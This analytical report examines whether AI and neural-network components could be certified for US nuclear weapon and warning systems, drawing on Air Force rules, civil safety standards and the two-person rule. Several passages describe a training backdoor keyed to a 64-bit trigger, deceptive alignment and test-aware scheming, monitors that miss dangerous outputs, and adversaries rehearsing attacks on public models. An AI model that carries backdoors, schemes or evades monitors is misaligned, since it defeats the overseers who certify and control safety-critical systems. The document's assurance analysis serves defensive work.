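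Weapons engineers have argued before about whether to calculate failure probabilities. Around 1970, contractors were using fault trees, a related method, to calculate launch safety for the Minuteman missile. Stevens found the tiny probabilities they produced "unsupportable" and agreed with a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site not to assign probabilities in their own safety analyses. In 1994, a working group under the Department of Energy proposed bringing probabilistic methods from civil nuclear power into weapons safety, much as Saltini and Pan propose for command systems. Stevens objected that this would replace Sandia's reliance on first principles and protective features, and that assessors would concentrate on defending their numbers to reviewers. Stevens had a stake in the dispute, having spent a career building Sandia's approach.

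The Department of Energy now requires its weapon designs to meet the probability limits in the Walske criteria. When its staff and contractors handle nuclear explosives, they don't have to meet a probability limit, but they must show that two independent measures would stop every credible path to a detonation.

Hellman gives a good reply to the charge of false precision in a chapter on the risk of nuclear war. He accepts that human behavior makes the standard methods hard to apply, but argues that an estimate can be useful even if it is off by a factor of 10 or 100. An event tree can show that one weak check contributes most of the risk, or that adding a model to a warning center increases the risk, even when nobody believes the total probability. But it can't show that a system's failure probability is below one in 10 million when the inputs are uncertain by a factor of 100.

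Saltini and Pan acknowledge that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That benefit depends on how countries treat a component whose risk nobody can estimate. The ceiling has some force if the component must be left out, but if officials need a number before they can install it, they will probably produce an unreliable one.

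## Certifying the software

Nobody can show by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion uses, so the Air Force also controls how developers write weapon software and who checks it. Its rules have no separate certification process for AI, so a learned component would need the same certification as any other software.

### Who applies and who decides

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020) sets out the steps for certification. The program manager, who runs the development or upgrade of a weapon system, applies by sending the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center an impact statement that describes the new item and what it could affect. The center consults the Air Force Safety Center and the command that will use the item. If none of them sees any effect on certification, the manager gets a "no impact" letter and the process ends. Otherwise,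 the Nuclear Weapons Center lists the certification tasks, and the manager writes a detailed plan for completing them.

Several offices then make separate decisions, though not every item needs all of them:

- The Safety Center decides whether the design meets the nuclear safety criteria.
- The Nuclear Weapons Center decides whether the item is compatible with the weapon.
- An under secretary of defense approves the safety rules for operating the weapon system.
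- The office responsible for technical manuals approves the procedures that crews will follow.
- The using command trains, screens and inspects the first unit that will have the item.

The commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center signs a letter when all the tasks are complete, and the item goes on the Master Nuclear Certification List. An item marked "Design" on that list has passed the design checks, but only items marked "Nuclear" may support nuclear operations.

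### Three levels of checking

For software, the Safety Center also chooses how thorough the check must be. The Department of the Air Force's manual on weapon software describes three levels: regression testing, the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), and the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA).

| | Regression testing | NSATE | NSCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it should establish | An update hasn't disturbed critical signals | The software does what the safety requirements demand | The software does that and nothing unsafe, even if someone tried to sabotage it |
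| Who does it | Usually the developer | An independent organization | An independent organization |
| Test procedures | The developer's own | May include the developer's | The checkers write their own to look for sabotage |
| Typical software | An updated program that exchanges data with critical software | Navigation software and test equipment | Software that can start, alter or validate a critical signal |

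Regression testing applies only to updates that do not change the nuclear code and that the Safety Center has judged unlikely to affect nuclear functions. The developer reruns the tests showing that critical signals operate only when authorized and that commands to make the weapon safe always work.

An NSATE team follows the software from requirements through design to finished code, looking for places where it falls short of the safety criteria. The team assumes that any defects are honest mistakes. An NSCCA team does the same work but also looks for defects planted on purpose. It must also protect its own work from sabotage by keeping code, tools and test procedures in a system with an unforgeable record of who changed what. It reports any signs of sabotage directly to the Safety Center.

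Both kinds of check should end with a rebuild. The team compiles the source code with its own copy of the tools and compares the result, bit for bit, with the program the developer delivered. Any difference means the delivered program may not have come from the code the team read.

### Keeping the checkers independent

The manual has detailed rules to stop developers from influencing the checkers or learning how they work:

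- The two groups may not belong to the same company. If both are in the government, they may not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency.
- The developer may not employ a former checker on the same program for three years, or for the length of the latest software release cycle if that is longer. The same contractor may still hire that person for other work.
- Checkers sign nondisclosure agreements and keep their methods and test plans from the developer. They should even word defect reports so that the developer can't tell which test found the problem.
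- Checkers get their tools from the original suppliers where they can. The two groups may share a laboratory, but not at the same time.

Withholding the tests matters even more for a learned component than for ordinary software. Training on leaked test cases will automatically fit the network to them, whereas a programmer who knows the tests has to decide to cheat. The network will then score well on those cases without being any better at the task. Defect reports can also leak the tests if the developer retrains after each one until no more defects are reported. Checkers would therefore need new test cases for every retrained version.

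### A trained network against the rules

Suppose a maintenance shop wants to use a small neural network in a test set, the equipment that checks parts before they go into a weapon system. This test set checks the part that carries the command that makes the weapon safe. Engineers train the network on electrical recordings from good and damaged parts, then freeze it. The network has 200,000 weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its only outputs are "pass" and "fail".

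This is a modest use of AI, and the network never handles a live signal. But a wrong "pass" could leave crews with a weapon they can't make safe, so the manual's guidelines call for an NSATE. The general rules for weapon software then also apply. The table compares this network with a commercial language model doing the same job.

| Rule | Small frozen network | Commercial language model |
|---|---|---|
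| The fielded version matches the certified one bit for bit | Meets | Meets only if the program holds its own frozen copy |
| Software can't modify its own instructions | Meets | Meets in letter only |
| Critical routines serve one purpose | Meets in letter only | Fails |
| Requirements trace to units of code | Meets in letter only | Fails |
| Outside code gets a full review | Meets if the engineers write and train everything themselves | Fails |
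| Source code is intelligible and easily audited | Fails | Fails |

**Matching versions.** A frozen network is a file of numbers, its weights, so comparing two copies is easy. Rebuilding the network from source is harder, because it isn't clear what counts as the source. If it is the weights, the checkers can copy them, but that doesn't show where the weights came from. If it is the training data, the checkers have to retrain the network and get the same 200,000 weights.

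That can go wrong because computers do much of the training arithmetic in parallel, and the order of additions affects the rounding. If a computer keeps three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 when it adds from left to right and rounds after each step, but 1.01 when it adds the small numbers first. For a small network, engineers can keep the order and the random choices the same each time. Customers of a commercial language model don't have its training data and couldn't afford to repeat the training.

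**Self-modification.** Engineers can put the weights in read-only memory, as the manual requires for constants. But even with frozen weights, each word a language model generates is fed back to it as input and affects what it does next. Its own output can therefore act, in effect, as a new instruction.

The single-purpose rule doesn't apply to the test set, which handles no live signals. If a network did have to meet the rule, someone could argue that it has a single purpose because it only outputs "pass" or "fail". But the rule is useful because a reviewer can see that a short routine does nothing else, which nobody can see in a network.

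The manual calls for tracing every safety requirement down to the smallest unit of software, typically one function. In ordinary code, a requirement to reject parts that take more than five milliseconds to respond would trace to a line that compares the response time with five, but in the network it would trace to all 200,000 weights. Engineers could truthfully list the function that runs the network, but that wouldn't help anyone find an error. It would be better to put that requirement in ordinary code and use the network only for damage that engineers can't describe with a rule.

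**Outside code.** Developers may not use open-source or commercial software unless its source code is available and they have fully reviewed it. This is a serious obstacle to using the usual machine-learning software, which is very large. Some of it also compiles code while running, which the manual forbids. Engineers could avoid the problem by writing the network's arithmetic themselves in a few hundred lines of C, one of the three languages the manual recommends. Weights trained by someone else would still be a problem, because being able to download them doesn't make it possible to review them.

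The small network clearly fails the rule that source code must be readable. An auditor can read the few hundred lines of C, but they only multiply and add. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and reading those one by one reveals almost nothing about it. The manual explicitly applies this rule to auto-generated code, so the weights are not exempt just because a training program produced them.

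The rule says source code "should" be intelligible, which is weaker than "shall". But an accompanying binding requirement obliges the program office to give the checkers enough data to determine conclusively whether the software complies. Without readable source code, the checkers would have to rely mostly on tests.

Tests are particularly weak at detecting sabotage. Suppose someone trained the network to pass any part whose recording contains a particular 64-bit value. A careful reader could spot such a rule in ordinary code, but in the network it would be spread across weights that look like all the others. Trying every possible value at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. The checkers could guard against swapped weights by retraining the network, but this wouldn't help if someone had tampered with the training data. An NSCCA of a network therefore can't offer much assurance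 against sabotage, even though that is the main reason to do one.

Some of the remaining rules suit networks well. A simple network does the same number of calculations for every input, so its timing is predictable, and it can reserve all its memory at startup. Other rules become too easy to satisfy. The manual's preferred way to show that a program contains no unused code is to run tests until every line has executed. A handful of inputs will do that in a network, but this does not show whether the weights are any good.

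### What happens when a rule can't be met

A program office that can't comply with a rule should ask for a deviation, which is formal permission to depart from it. The U.S. Air Force treats full compliance with the design criteria as adequate rigor and requires no further risk assessment. A program that departs from a criterion and relies on some other protection must show by a probabilistic risk assessment that the total risk is no worse than "high". A learned component needs this assessment because nobody can read it, but that also makes it hard to establish the failure probability that the assessment requires.

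The engineers with the test set could make the case much easier by keeping the old test. If a part also has to pass an ordinary program with fixed limits, the network may still waste good parts by failing them, but passing a bad part leaves the weapon no worse than before. This works as long as nobody later relaxes the fixed limits because the network seems accurate.

### Updates and retraining

Many software companies use continuous delivery, in which each new version goes to users as soon as it passes automated tests. An attachment added to the manual in 2022 forbids this for any software that needs an NSATE or NSCCA, because new versions would reach the weapon without the independent checkers seeing them.

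Continuous delivery is acceptable for noncritical software if the critical software never processes its output. The critical software may send out status messages over a one-way link. The noncritical software also can't have the means to decrypt critical signals. The independent checkers review the release process, and every release goes through automated regression testing. After enough changes to the noncritical software, the Safety Center can demand a new check of the critical software, even if the critical software hasn't changed.

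A model that its developer updates every week could therefore read status messages and suggest repairs to a mechanic, but no critical software could use its suggestions. The regression tests would mainly check the connections between the programs, so they probably wouldn't detect an update that made the suggestions worse.

After an ordinary software update, testers often save work by concentrating on the lines that changed and whatever depends on them. They can't narrow their testing this way after retraining a neural network, because retraining usually changes nearly every weight.

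The manual also contains a loophole. Updates to test equipment don't need an NSATE if they only change "constants that only affect the limits of one or more tests". The drafters were presumably thinking of changes such as moving a voltage limit from 27.5 to 28. But software also handles a network's weights as constants, so a program office in a hurry could describe a completely retrained network as an adjustment of limits, a reading the Safety Center should reject.

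The manual doesn't mention AI or machine learning. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that the 2025 rewriting session brought together more than 80 specialists, and that its aims included giving developers more flexibility and keeping up with emerging technology. The announcement doesn't mention AI either. The separate instruction on the certification process was last revised in March 2026, mostly to add a tracking tool and update references. A new edition of the manual would help most by specifying whether weights are code, data or constants, because many of the answers above depend on it.

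### Cost and delay

No public figure seems to exist for the cost of certifying software on recent programs such as the Sentinel missile or the B-21 bomber. The Government Accountability Office's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) puts the cost of the whole Sentinel program, which will replace the Minuteman III, at no less than $141 billion. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) described the program as 81% over budget. The missile's first flight has slipped about four years, to March 2028. Sentinel also shows how slow nuclear software development can be. More than five years after development began, the Air Force and its contractor still hadn't settled the software design or the measures for tracking its progress.

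None of this shows that certification caused the delay. The delay may instead have held up certification, since the Safety Center certifies only complete releases. When software is late, the checkers will probably have to work at the end of the schedule, when the pressure to approve it is greatest.

Under the rules, the program pays for a second organization with its own tools and test procedures, and that organization must repeat much of its work when critical code changes. For a learned component, the delay may matter more than the expense. If the checks took nine months and the developer retrained the network every three months, the certified version would be three versions old by the time it was approved.

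GAO also warns that the Minuteman III may have to serve until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. Its software will need maintenance all that time, and the manual requires programmers to keep using the original language unless the Safety Center approves a change. Few programmers know old languages well, which is one reason to expect program offices to turn to AI.

### Code that AI writes or checks

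Using a language model to write code is very different from running one in the weapon system, because the model produces ordinary source code, which people can read, trace to requirements and rebuild bit for bit. The manual already allows auto-generated code if it meets the same requirements as any other code. Once the code is finished, developers can switch off the model, so its unpredictability no longer matters.

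The amount of code could still be a problem. At an assumed but reasonable pace of 150 lines an hour, an auditor would need more than three working years to read a million lines. A model can write them far faster. That speed helps only if auditors can keep up, so a program office should limit the amount of code it accepts as well as set standards for its quality.

The rules on tools also need to be extended to cover AI models. Compilers don't need certification, but developers must buy them in a way that protects against tampering, for example through a "blind buy", in which the supplier doesn't know that the customer builds nuclear weapon systems. As worded, this rule covers only tools that turn source code into machine code, so it wouldn't apply to a model that turns English into C. Such a model poses much the same danger, and secrecy is harder to keep, because a programmer who asks an online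 model for a routine to handle a prearming signal tells the supplier what the software is for. It would be safer to run a copy of the model on the weapons program's own isolated computers.

Using AI to check code looks attractive because a person can confirm each defect it finds. An AI check that finds no defects is much weaker evidence and shouldn't replace the human review. The manual requires the checkers' report to name a verifier for each procedure, so a person would presumably still have to answer for the result.

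The independence rules cover companies, managers and staff, but they would not stop the developer and the checkers from using the same model. Each group could buy it separately and satisfy the requirement for independently acquired tools. But a model that makes a mistake when writing code may well miss the same mistake when reviewing, which would be a common-cause failure. The checkers should use a different model. Preferably, they would first plant known defects to compare its mistakes with those of the developer's model.

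Models also complicate the three-year limit on hiring. A checker who leaves can work elsewhere while the test methods go out of date, but a model can work for the checkers and the developer at the same time. If the checkers have trained a model on their methods, a developer who got a copy would have all of those methods at once. Such a model should never leave the checking organization.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads, already uses AI in the program to modernize them, according to The Washington Times (2025). Software that the department has qualified for its own equipment doesn't need Air Force design certification if it runs in the same conditions, including the same processor and compiler. If AI wrote any of that software, the department's reviewers would have to catch its mistakes.

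## Judging foundation models by safety-critical standards

The Air Force's certification rules cover software on or near the weapon, but a foundation model is more likely to be used in a warning center or a planning office. Civil regulation is a better comparison for those uses. Aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants can also kill people, and their regulators have long had methods for deciding whether a machine is safe enough. Some regulators have spent years working out how to apply those methods to machine learning.

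### What assurance requires

Assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Suppose a railway wants a camera system that detects cars stuck on a level crossing and signals approaching trains to stop.

The engineers first define the use by type of crossing, train speed, light and weather. Approval for one use doesn't carry over to another. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its kind of flying. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) points out that they have no test for vehicles in general.

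The next step is a hazard analysis. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The camera might miss a car, spot it too late, or raise so many false alarms that train drivers ignore it. Engineers should try to eliminate a hazard before trying to reduce it, so they also have to ask whether the railway should build a bridge instead.

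The analysis leads to a target. If a car gets stuck in front of a train once a year, and the railway will accept one collision in 2,000 years, the system may miss no more than one stuck car in 2,000. Rail signaling and many other industries sort such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Acceptable failures, per time the system has to act |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
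| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The camera system needs SIL 3. Aviation instead grades software by the consequences of failure, on five design assurance levels from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". A higher level requires more rigorous development.

Finally, the engineers need evidence for a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "The system misses fewer than one stuck car in 2,000 at crossings of this type," rather than "The system is safe." About 6,000 realistic trials without a miss would support that specific claim, and repeated misses would refute it.

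Engineers often set all this out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. British regulators expect operators to keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. A risk owner must then accept the remaining risk.

### Where the civil standards stop

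American and European aviation regulators both expect machine learning to fly, and neither has finished writing the rules for it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates learned AI, which developers train and then freeze, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA expects its regulations to be adequate for learned AI because they require only that a system does its job and that its failures are tolerable. But its detailed software guidance has engineers derive each low-level requirement from the one above it, and a trained network breaks this sequence of requirements, just as it does under the Air Force's tracing rule. To address this, the FAA proposes extensive stress testing and starting with functions whose failure would be minor. It regards learning AI as a research topic.

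The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone into more detail, sorting AI by how much people hand over to it (EASA, 2026). Level 0 AI processes information in the background, Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 acts with little or no real-time human involvement. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

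EASA followed with a broader, non-binding draft in June 2026, adding Level 3 and reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, explains how EASA would replace traceability. Because nobody can check every behavior of a learned system, developers would specify the conditions it can handle and show that it works within them. The draft would allow limited use of off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on how critical their task may be. Systems that demonstrably make flying safer overall could drop one assurance level, except where a failure would be catastrophic.

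The industry standard that should supply the practical detail is late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's responsible working group, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on December 31, 2026.

Outside aviation, the technical report ISO/IEC (2024) covers three arrangements for AI in safety systems: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep an AI-controlled machine safe, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. ISO/IEC is preparing a fuller series, but one part was still a committee draft in April 2026. For medical devices, ISO (2026) issued guidance on machine learning in June that explicitly excludes language models and generative AI.

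So a small frozen network has a route to approval for modest jobs, though parts of that route are unfinished. There doesn't appear to be any approved way to use a foundation model in a function whose failure could be catastrophic.

### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI developers have kept the vocabulary of assurance but dropped most of its content. They call this "safety revisionism".

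Khlaaf and West begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought experts should estimate risks and society should decide how much risk to tolerate. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit matching the ordinary risks of daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers can show that a system is safe enough only after someone has set a limit like this. Khlaaf and West find that nobody has set one for AI, so the companies selling the models choose their own and justify looser limits by citing a race with China.

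They trace the change through several terms:

| Term | In safety engineering | In AI development, according to Khlaaf and West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, property or the environment | Aligning a model with human intentions, or limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities |
| Safety case | An argument that a system meets a limit already set | A source of the developer's own targets |
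| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests how well an organization detects and responds | Probing a model for harmful outputs, then adjusting its safeguards |
| Evaluation | Tests against the requirements of one application | General benchmarks, such as puzzles |

The complaint about vague claims is hard to answer. Khlaaf and West cite developers' proposed claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which give no probability and don't define catastrophe. Unlike the claim about stuck cars, these claims could not be refuted by any set of trials.

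Their historical account is less convincing. They credit American safety thresholds largely to democratic deliberation, even for nuclear systems during the Cold War. That may describe civil nuclear power, but officials and engineers settled the Walske criteria for nuclear weapons among themselves. The weapons program had a customer who set the numerical limits and could refuse a weapon that missed them. The Pentagon could do the same for AI without a national debate, though it would be deciding how much risk to accept for the public as well as for itself.

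Khlaaf and West also say that deep neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data. That is too absolute for the models of late 2026, which have solved problems nobody had solved before. The argument about thresholds doesn't depend on that claim, because even a very capable model needs a limit to meet.

Their argument against using human performance as the standard is more convincing. Officers make familiar mistakes, and people have spent decades adding checklists and second signatures to catch them. A model with half the average officer's error rate may fail in places where nobody has put a check, so a lower error rate alone is not enough reason to approve it.

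### Sharing a model with the enemy

In an earlier paper, *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) make the security case against commercial models in particular. They complain that policymakers worry about AI helping someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons while armies already use it for surveillance and targeting. Much of the paper concerns the personal data that developers collect to train commercial models, which could help an army compile target lists.

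The most important point for nuclear systems is that a military model adapted from a commercial one shares its foundation with a product anyone can use. An adversary can query that product to test whether a particular document was in the training data, recover some of that data, or train an imitation, all without stealing the model.

An adversary could also rehearse attacks on the public version of the model, searching for wording that makes it misread a sensor report and saving what it finds for a crisis. Extra training on military data might block some of these attacks, but nobody could count on it to block them all. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that governments may have to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models. That would be expensive, and the separate models would probably be less capable, but it still looks like the right default for any system that feeds into nuclear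 warning.

### Safety cases written at the end

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has drafted templates for them. Feakins and colleagues, safety and law researchers at the University of York, call these alignment safety cases and find that most of them start too late. The developer trains a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to release. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as checking whether an engine survives hitting a bird, but passing them isn't enough to show that an airliner is safe. The makers rely on design decisions they made years earlier to reduce the chance of harm.

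Some of the arguments also don't explain why their evidence supports their claims. One template goes directly from evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. It needs to explain why that evidence is sufficient, for example why a model that failed the testers' hacking exercises would also fail for a patient attacker with better tools. Without that explanation, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms what its authors had already decided.

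Feakins and colleagues list deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but has other aims, as a hazard to analyze like any other. Khlaaf and West disagree, regarding claims about models undermining their developers as hypothetical and a distraction. Feakins and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a hazard analysis is supposed to include events that haven't happened yet, and nuclear software reviewers already look for sabotage even when they have no reason to suspect it.

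Their worked example also shows how much work remains. They break "does not lead to catastrophic impact" into specific hazards, then into controls during development, at release and afterward, but the diagram mostly has placeholders such as "X%" instead of results. Elsewhere they cite one real figure, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who reported cutting a model's rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. That is at least a tenfold reduction, the minimum for SIL 1. Even reaching SIL 1 depends on the tests resembling real use and on the model not behaving better because it has detected a test.

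### Putting a monitor around the model

Defenders of foundation models can reply that a reliable system may contain an unreliable part. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US transport report, examines one way to build such a system, called run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks the AI's output during operation. If the AI proposes a turn too steep for the aircraft, the monitor rejects it and hands control to a conventional autopilot.

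Suppose a model proposes something dangerous 2% of the time and the monitor misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000. A dangerous command then gets through once in 50,000 proposals, which is good enough for SIL 4. But this result depends mostly on the monitor's ability to recognize danger. If half of the dangerous proposals look normal to it, a dangerous command gets through about once in 100 proposals, or 500 times as often.

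A monitor can check a bank angle against a safe range that engineers have calculated, but no such range exists for a paragraph summarizing radar tracks and intelligence reports. A monitor that could verify the summary would make the model unnecessary. Monitors therefore work for equipment with physical limits but not for most warning and advice. Nemko Digital lists voting among several AI models as another safeguard, but different models can fail on the same question, as 15 of 18 did on one question in Google's benchmark.

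### When advice needs less evidence

EASA has a sensible rule for AI tools. A tool may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without verifying it, the tool needs a level of approval that matches the risk.

Under this rule, how a system is judged depends on whether its users verify its output, even if it is labeled advisory. A mechanic who checks a chatbot's suggestion against the written procedure has verified it, but an officer with two minutes to read a model's summary of 40 reports has not and is relying on the model, regardless of how the user manual describes it.

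Khlaaf and West write that Israeli forces have used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages in Gaza, despite evidence that such models are less accurate in Arabic, and that the results helped identify targets. Errors can also accumulate when one model's output feeds into another. If one model translates a message, another summarizes it and another ranks the threat, and each is right 95% of the time, all three are right only about 86% of the time, but the person at the end sees only a single ranking.

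A third reply is that evaluation keeps improving, which is true. Newer benchmarks measure consistency as well as average scores, and Feakins and colleagues note that developers' own capability levels could develop into something like SILs. But a better general test still can't establish how many errors a warning center can tolerate. The center's own command has to write that requirement and then pay for tests against it. Khlaaf doubts that the Pentagon is moving in that direction. In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said that the Pentagon had recently cut its operational test office in half.

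### Looking inside the model

Arms inspectors once had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage, and they did so by measuring neutrons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* uses this case to show that AI inspectors lack a comparable measurement, because a model's weights don't outwardly show how it will act. Interpretability researchers try to fill that gap by working out what happens inside a network.

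Interpretability research has become useful, but it has not produced the full explanation an assessor would want. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, and toward safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

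In a safety case, that makes these tools useful for finding hazards. If one indicated that a warning model relied more on a radar track's time stamp than on its path, engineers could design a test to confirm this and then fix the problem. Finding no problems is much less useful, as with AI code review.

No one can yet include an interpretability monitor in the calculation as another barrier, either. To claim that it misses only one case in 1,000, testers would need to try it on about 3,000 known cases of hidden bad reasoning, and it would have to catch them all. Genuine cases are hard to collect, and planted ones may be easier to detect. The monitor also needs access to the model's internals, which customers who use a model over the internet usually don't have.

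### Who can change a deployed model

A vendor can change a model's behavior without retraining it. In 2025, xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf blamed an update of a few sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. A vendor can also alter the filters around a model, or quietly send some requests to a different model.

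In September 2026, a US appeals court considered a vendor's control of its models after delivery in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The dispute began over limits Anthropic wanted on military uses of its Claude models. By two votes to one, the court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That argument applies to every company that keeps control of a model after delivery, even one on good terms with the Pentagon. The ruling isn't evidence, however, that any vendor has altered a model in military service.

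The safety engineer objects to any outside change, even an improvement, because the version running is then no longer the one that was approved. This objection does not depend on loyalty.

The program therefore needs its own copies of the system prompt, the filters, the settings and the software that runs the model, as well as a frozen copy of the weights, and it should verify all of them before each use. The program then no longer receives the vendor's fixes automatically, and it loses whatever monitoring the vendor does. A government with its own copy can also strip out the vendor's safeguards, so the rules on who may approve a change have to bind the customer as well as the vendor.

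### Verdicts by use

Measured against the civil standards as they stood in December 2026, the main uses come out as follows.

| Use | Small frozen network | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Creating, checking or altering critical signals | No | No |
| Testing or controlling equipment within physical limits | Yes, if conventional checks meet the safety target without it | No, since a simpler tool can do the job |
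| Flagging possible missile launches | Yes, as an extra input with measured error rates and a separate sensor to check it | No |
| Summarizing evidence or proposing options during a crisis | Only for narrow tasks that someone can check in time | No |
| Planning and analysis in peacetime | Yes, with checking | Yes, from a frozen copy, if people check every important output against its sources |
| Maintenance advice, drafting code and office work | Yes | Yes, if someone independently verifies anything that reaches a weapon system |

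Refusing to let a foundation model write crisis summaries will be the most unpopular of the refusals, because a crisis is when leaders most want help handling too much information. Tired staff also write bad summaries, as a commander could fairly object, but they can explain which report they relied on and why, and a colleague can challenge them. The command can still use a foundation model to draft background papers and compare options months before a crisis, when analysts have time to find and correct its mistakes, and then use the corrected versions during the crisis.

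## Applying the two-person rule to people and machines

Most uses of AI that would pass the civil standards depend on a second check, by a person or by another program. Nuclear forces already have a strict two-person rule, and a program office short of staff might want to count a model as one of the two. Whether that is safe depends on why the rule works for people.

### What the rule requires

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) calls the rule the Two-Person Concept. It is meant to prevent a person acting alone from performing an incorrect or unauthorized act on a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Each must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), trained in nuclear surety and assigned to the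 task. Each must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to recognize a wrong step promptly. Anyone who sees a wrong step must act immediately to stop it, then report it.

A unit must report a violation if someone alone in the zone had the opportunity to tamper, even if they touched nothing. An emergency that threatens people or the weapon justifies departing from the rule, but a war-plan exercise does not.

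The Department of the Air Force also requires designers to build the two-person rule into equipment. No single operator can be able to send a missile's authorization or launch command, and every launch control center must be able to block an unauthorized one. In aircraft with more than one crew member, two people must each operate a physically separate consent control. If one person will fly such an aircraft in combat, the crew can set a bypass before takeoff but not in flight.

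The Department of the Air Force's software manual requires two human affirmations but doesn't say they must come from two people. The pilot of a single-seat aircraft can give both, so software can meet this requirement without satisfying the two-person rule.

### Why a second person helps

A second person adds protection only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. They also have to be competent, so two people with only interim PRP certification can't form a team, and an unqualified visitor to a no-lone zone needs an escort of two qualified people. The second person also needs the power to refuse. Either launch officer can keep their own center from sending the command by not operating a switch.

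Suppose two checks each fail once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both checks fail together once in a million times. But if a tenth of each check's failures are common-cause failures, in which a single fault such as an error in the manual both people use defeats both checks, they fail together about once in 10,000 times. Adding a third person who uses the same manual would barely improve the odds.

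Two people who share nothing, not even a manual, can still fail on the same case because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that one case in 100 is hard, and that each checker gets a tenth of the hard cases wrong and all the easy ones right. Each checker then fails on one case in 1,000. If their errors on the hard cases are otherwise unrelated, both fail on one case in 10,000.

### A model in the second seat

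The current rules don't let a model replace one of the two people. They require two individuals with PRP certification and human affirmations, and they forbid any system other than the authorization and launch controls from launching a missile. The rules could change, so the idea is still worth assessing on its merits.

In a storage vault, one technician might work on a weapon while a model watches through cameras. The model may be more independent than a human colleague, because it doesn't get tired on the same night shift or owe the technician a favor. But its competence is harder to establish. A colleague who understands the task may recognize a wrong step that nobody has made before. Testers could count how many staged errors the model catches, but this would measure its competence only on the kinds of error they had thought to stage.

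Giving the model the ability to refuse a step causes the most trouble. A human colleague can grab the technician's arm or ask for an explanation. The model can sound an alarm, but the people who respond may arrive too late. If it can cut power to the tools, it will sometimes stop proper work. A model that wrongly objects to 1% of 10,000 steps a year would interrupt work in the vault about twice a week.

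An AI model controlling the second switch in a launch control center could block a real order by failing. If its makers prevented that by having it turn its switch whenever the officer turned the first, the officer could send the launch command alone.

The rule for unqualified visitors suits a model better. The model may be present, but it doesn't count as one of the two required people, and both of them must be able to notice when it does something wrong. That is feasible with a slow-moving robot arm, but much less so with a model that produces pages of analysis.

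### One adviser for two people

A military command is more likely to give both people the same AI model than to replace one of them with it. This follows the two-person rule as written, but both people can end up relying on the model instead of judging independently.

Suppose two analysts separately judge whether missile alerts are real, and each is wrong about one alert in 100. They then start using a model that is wrong once in 200. When the model is right, each analyst is wrong once in 1,000, but when it is wrong, each follows it four times out of five.

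| Who reads the model's advice | First analyst wrong | Second analyst wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 310 |
| Only the first | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 |

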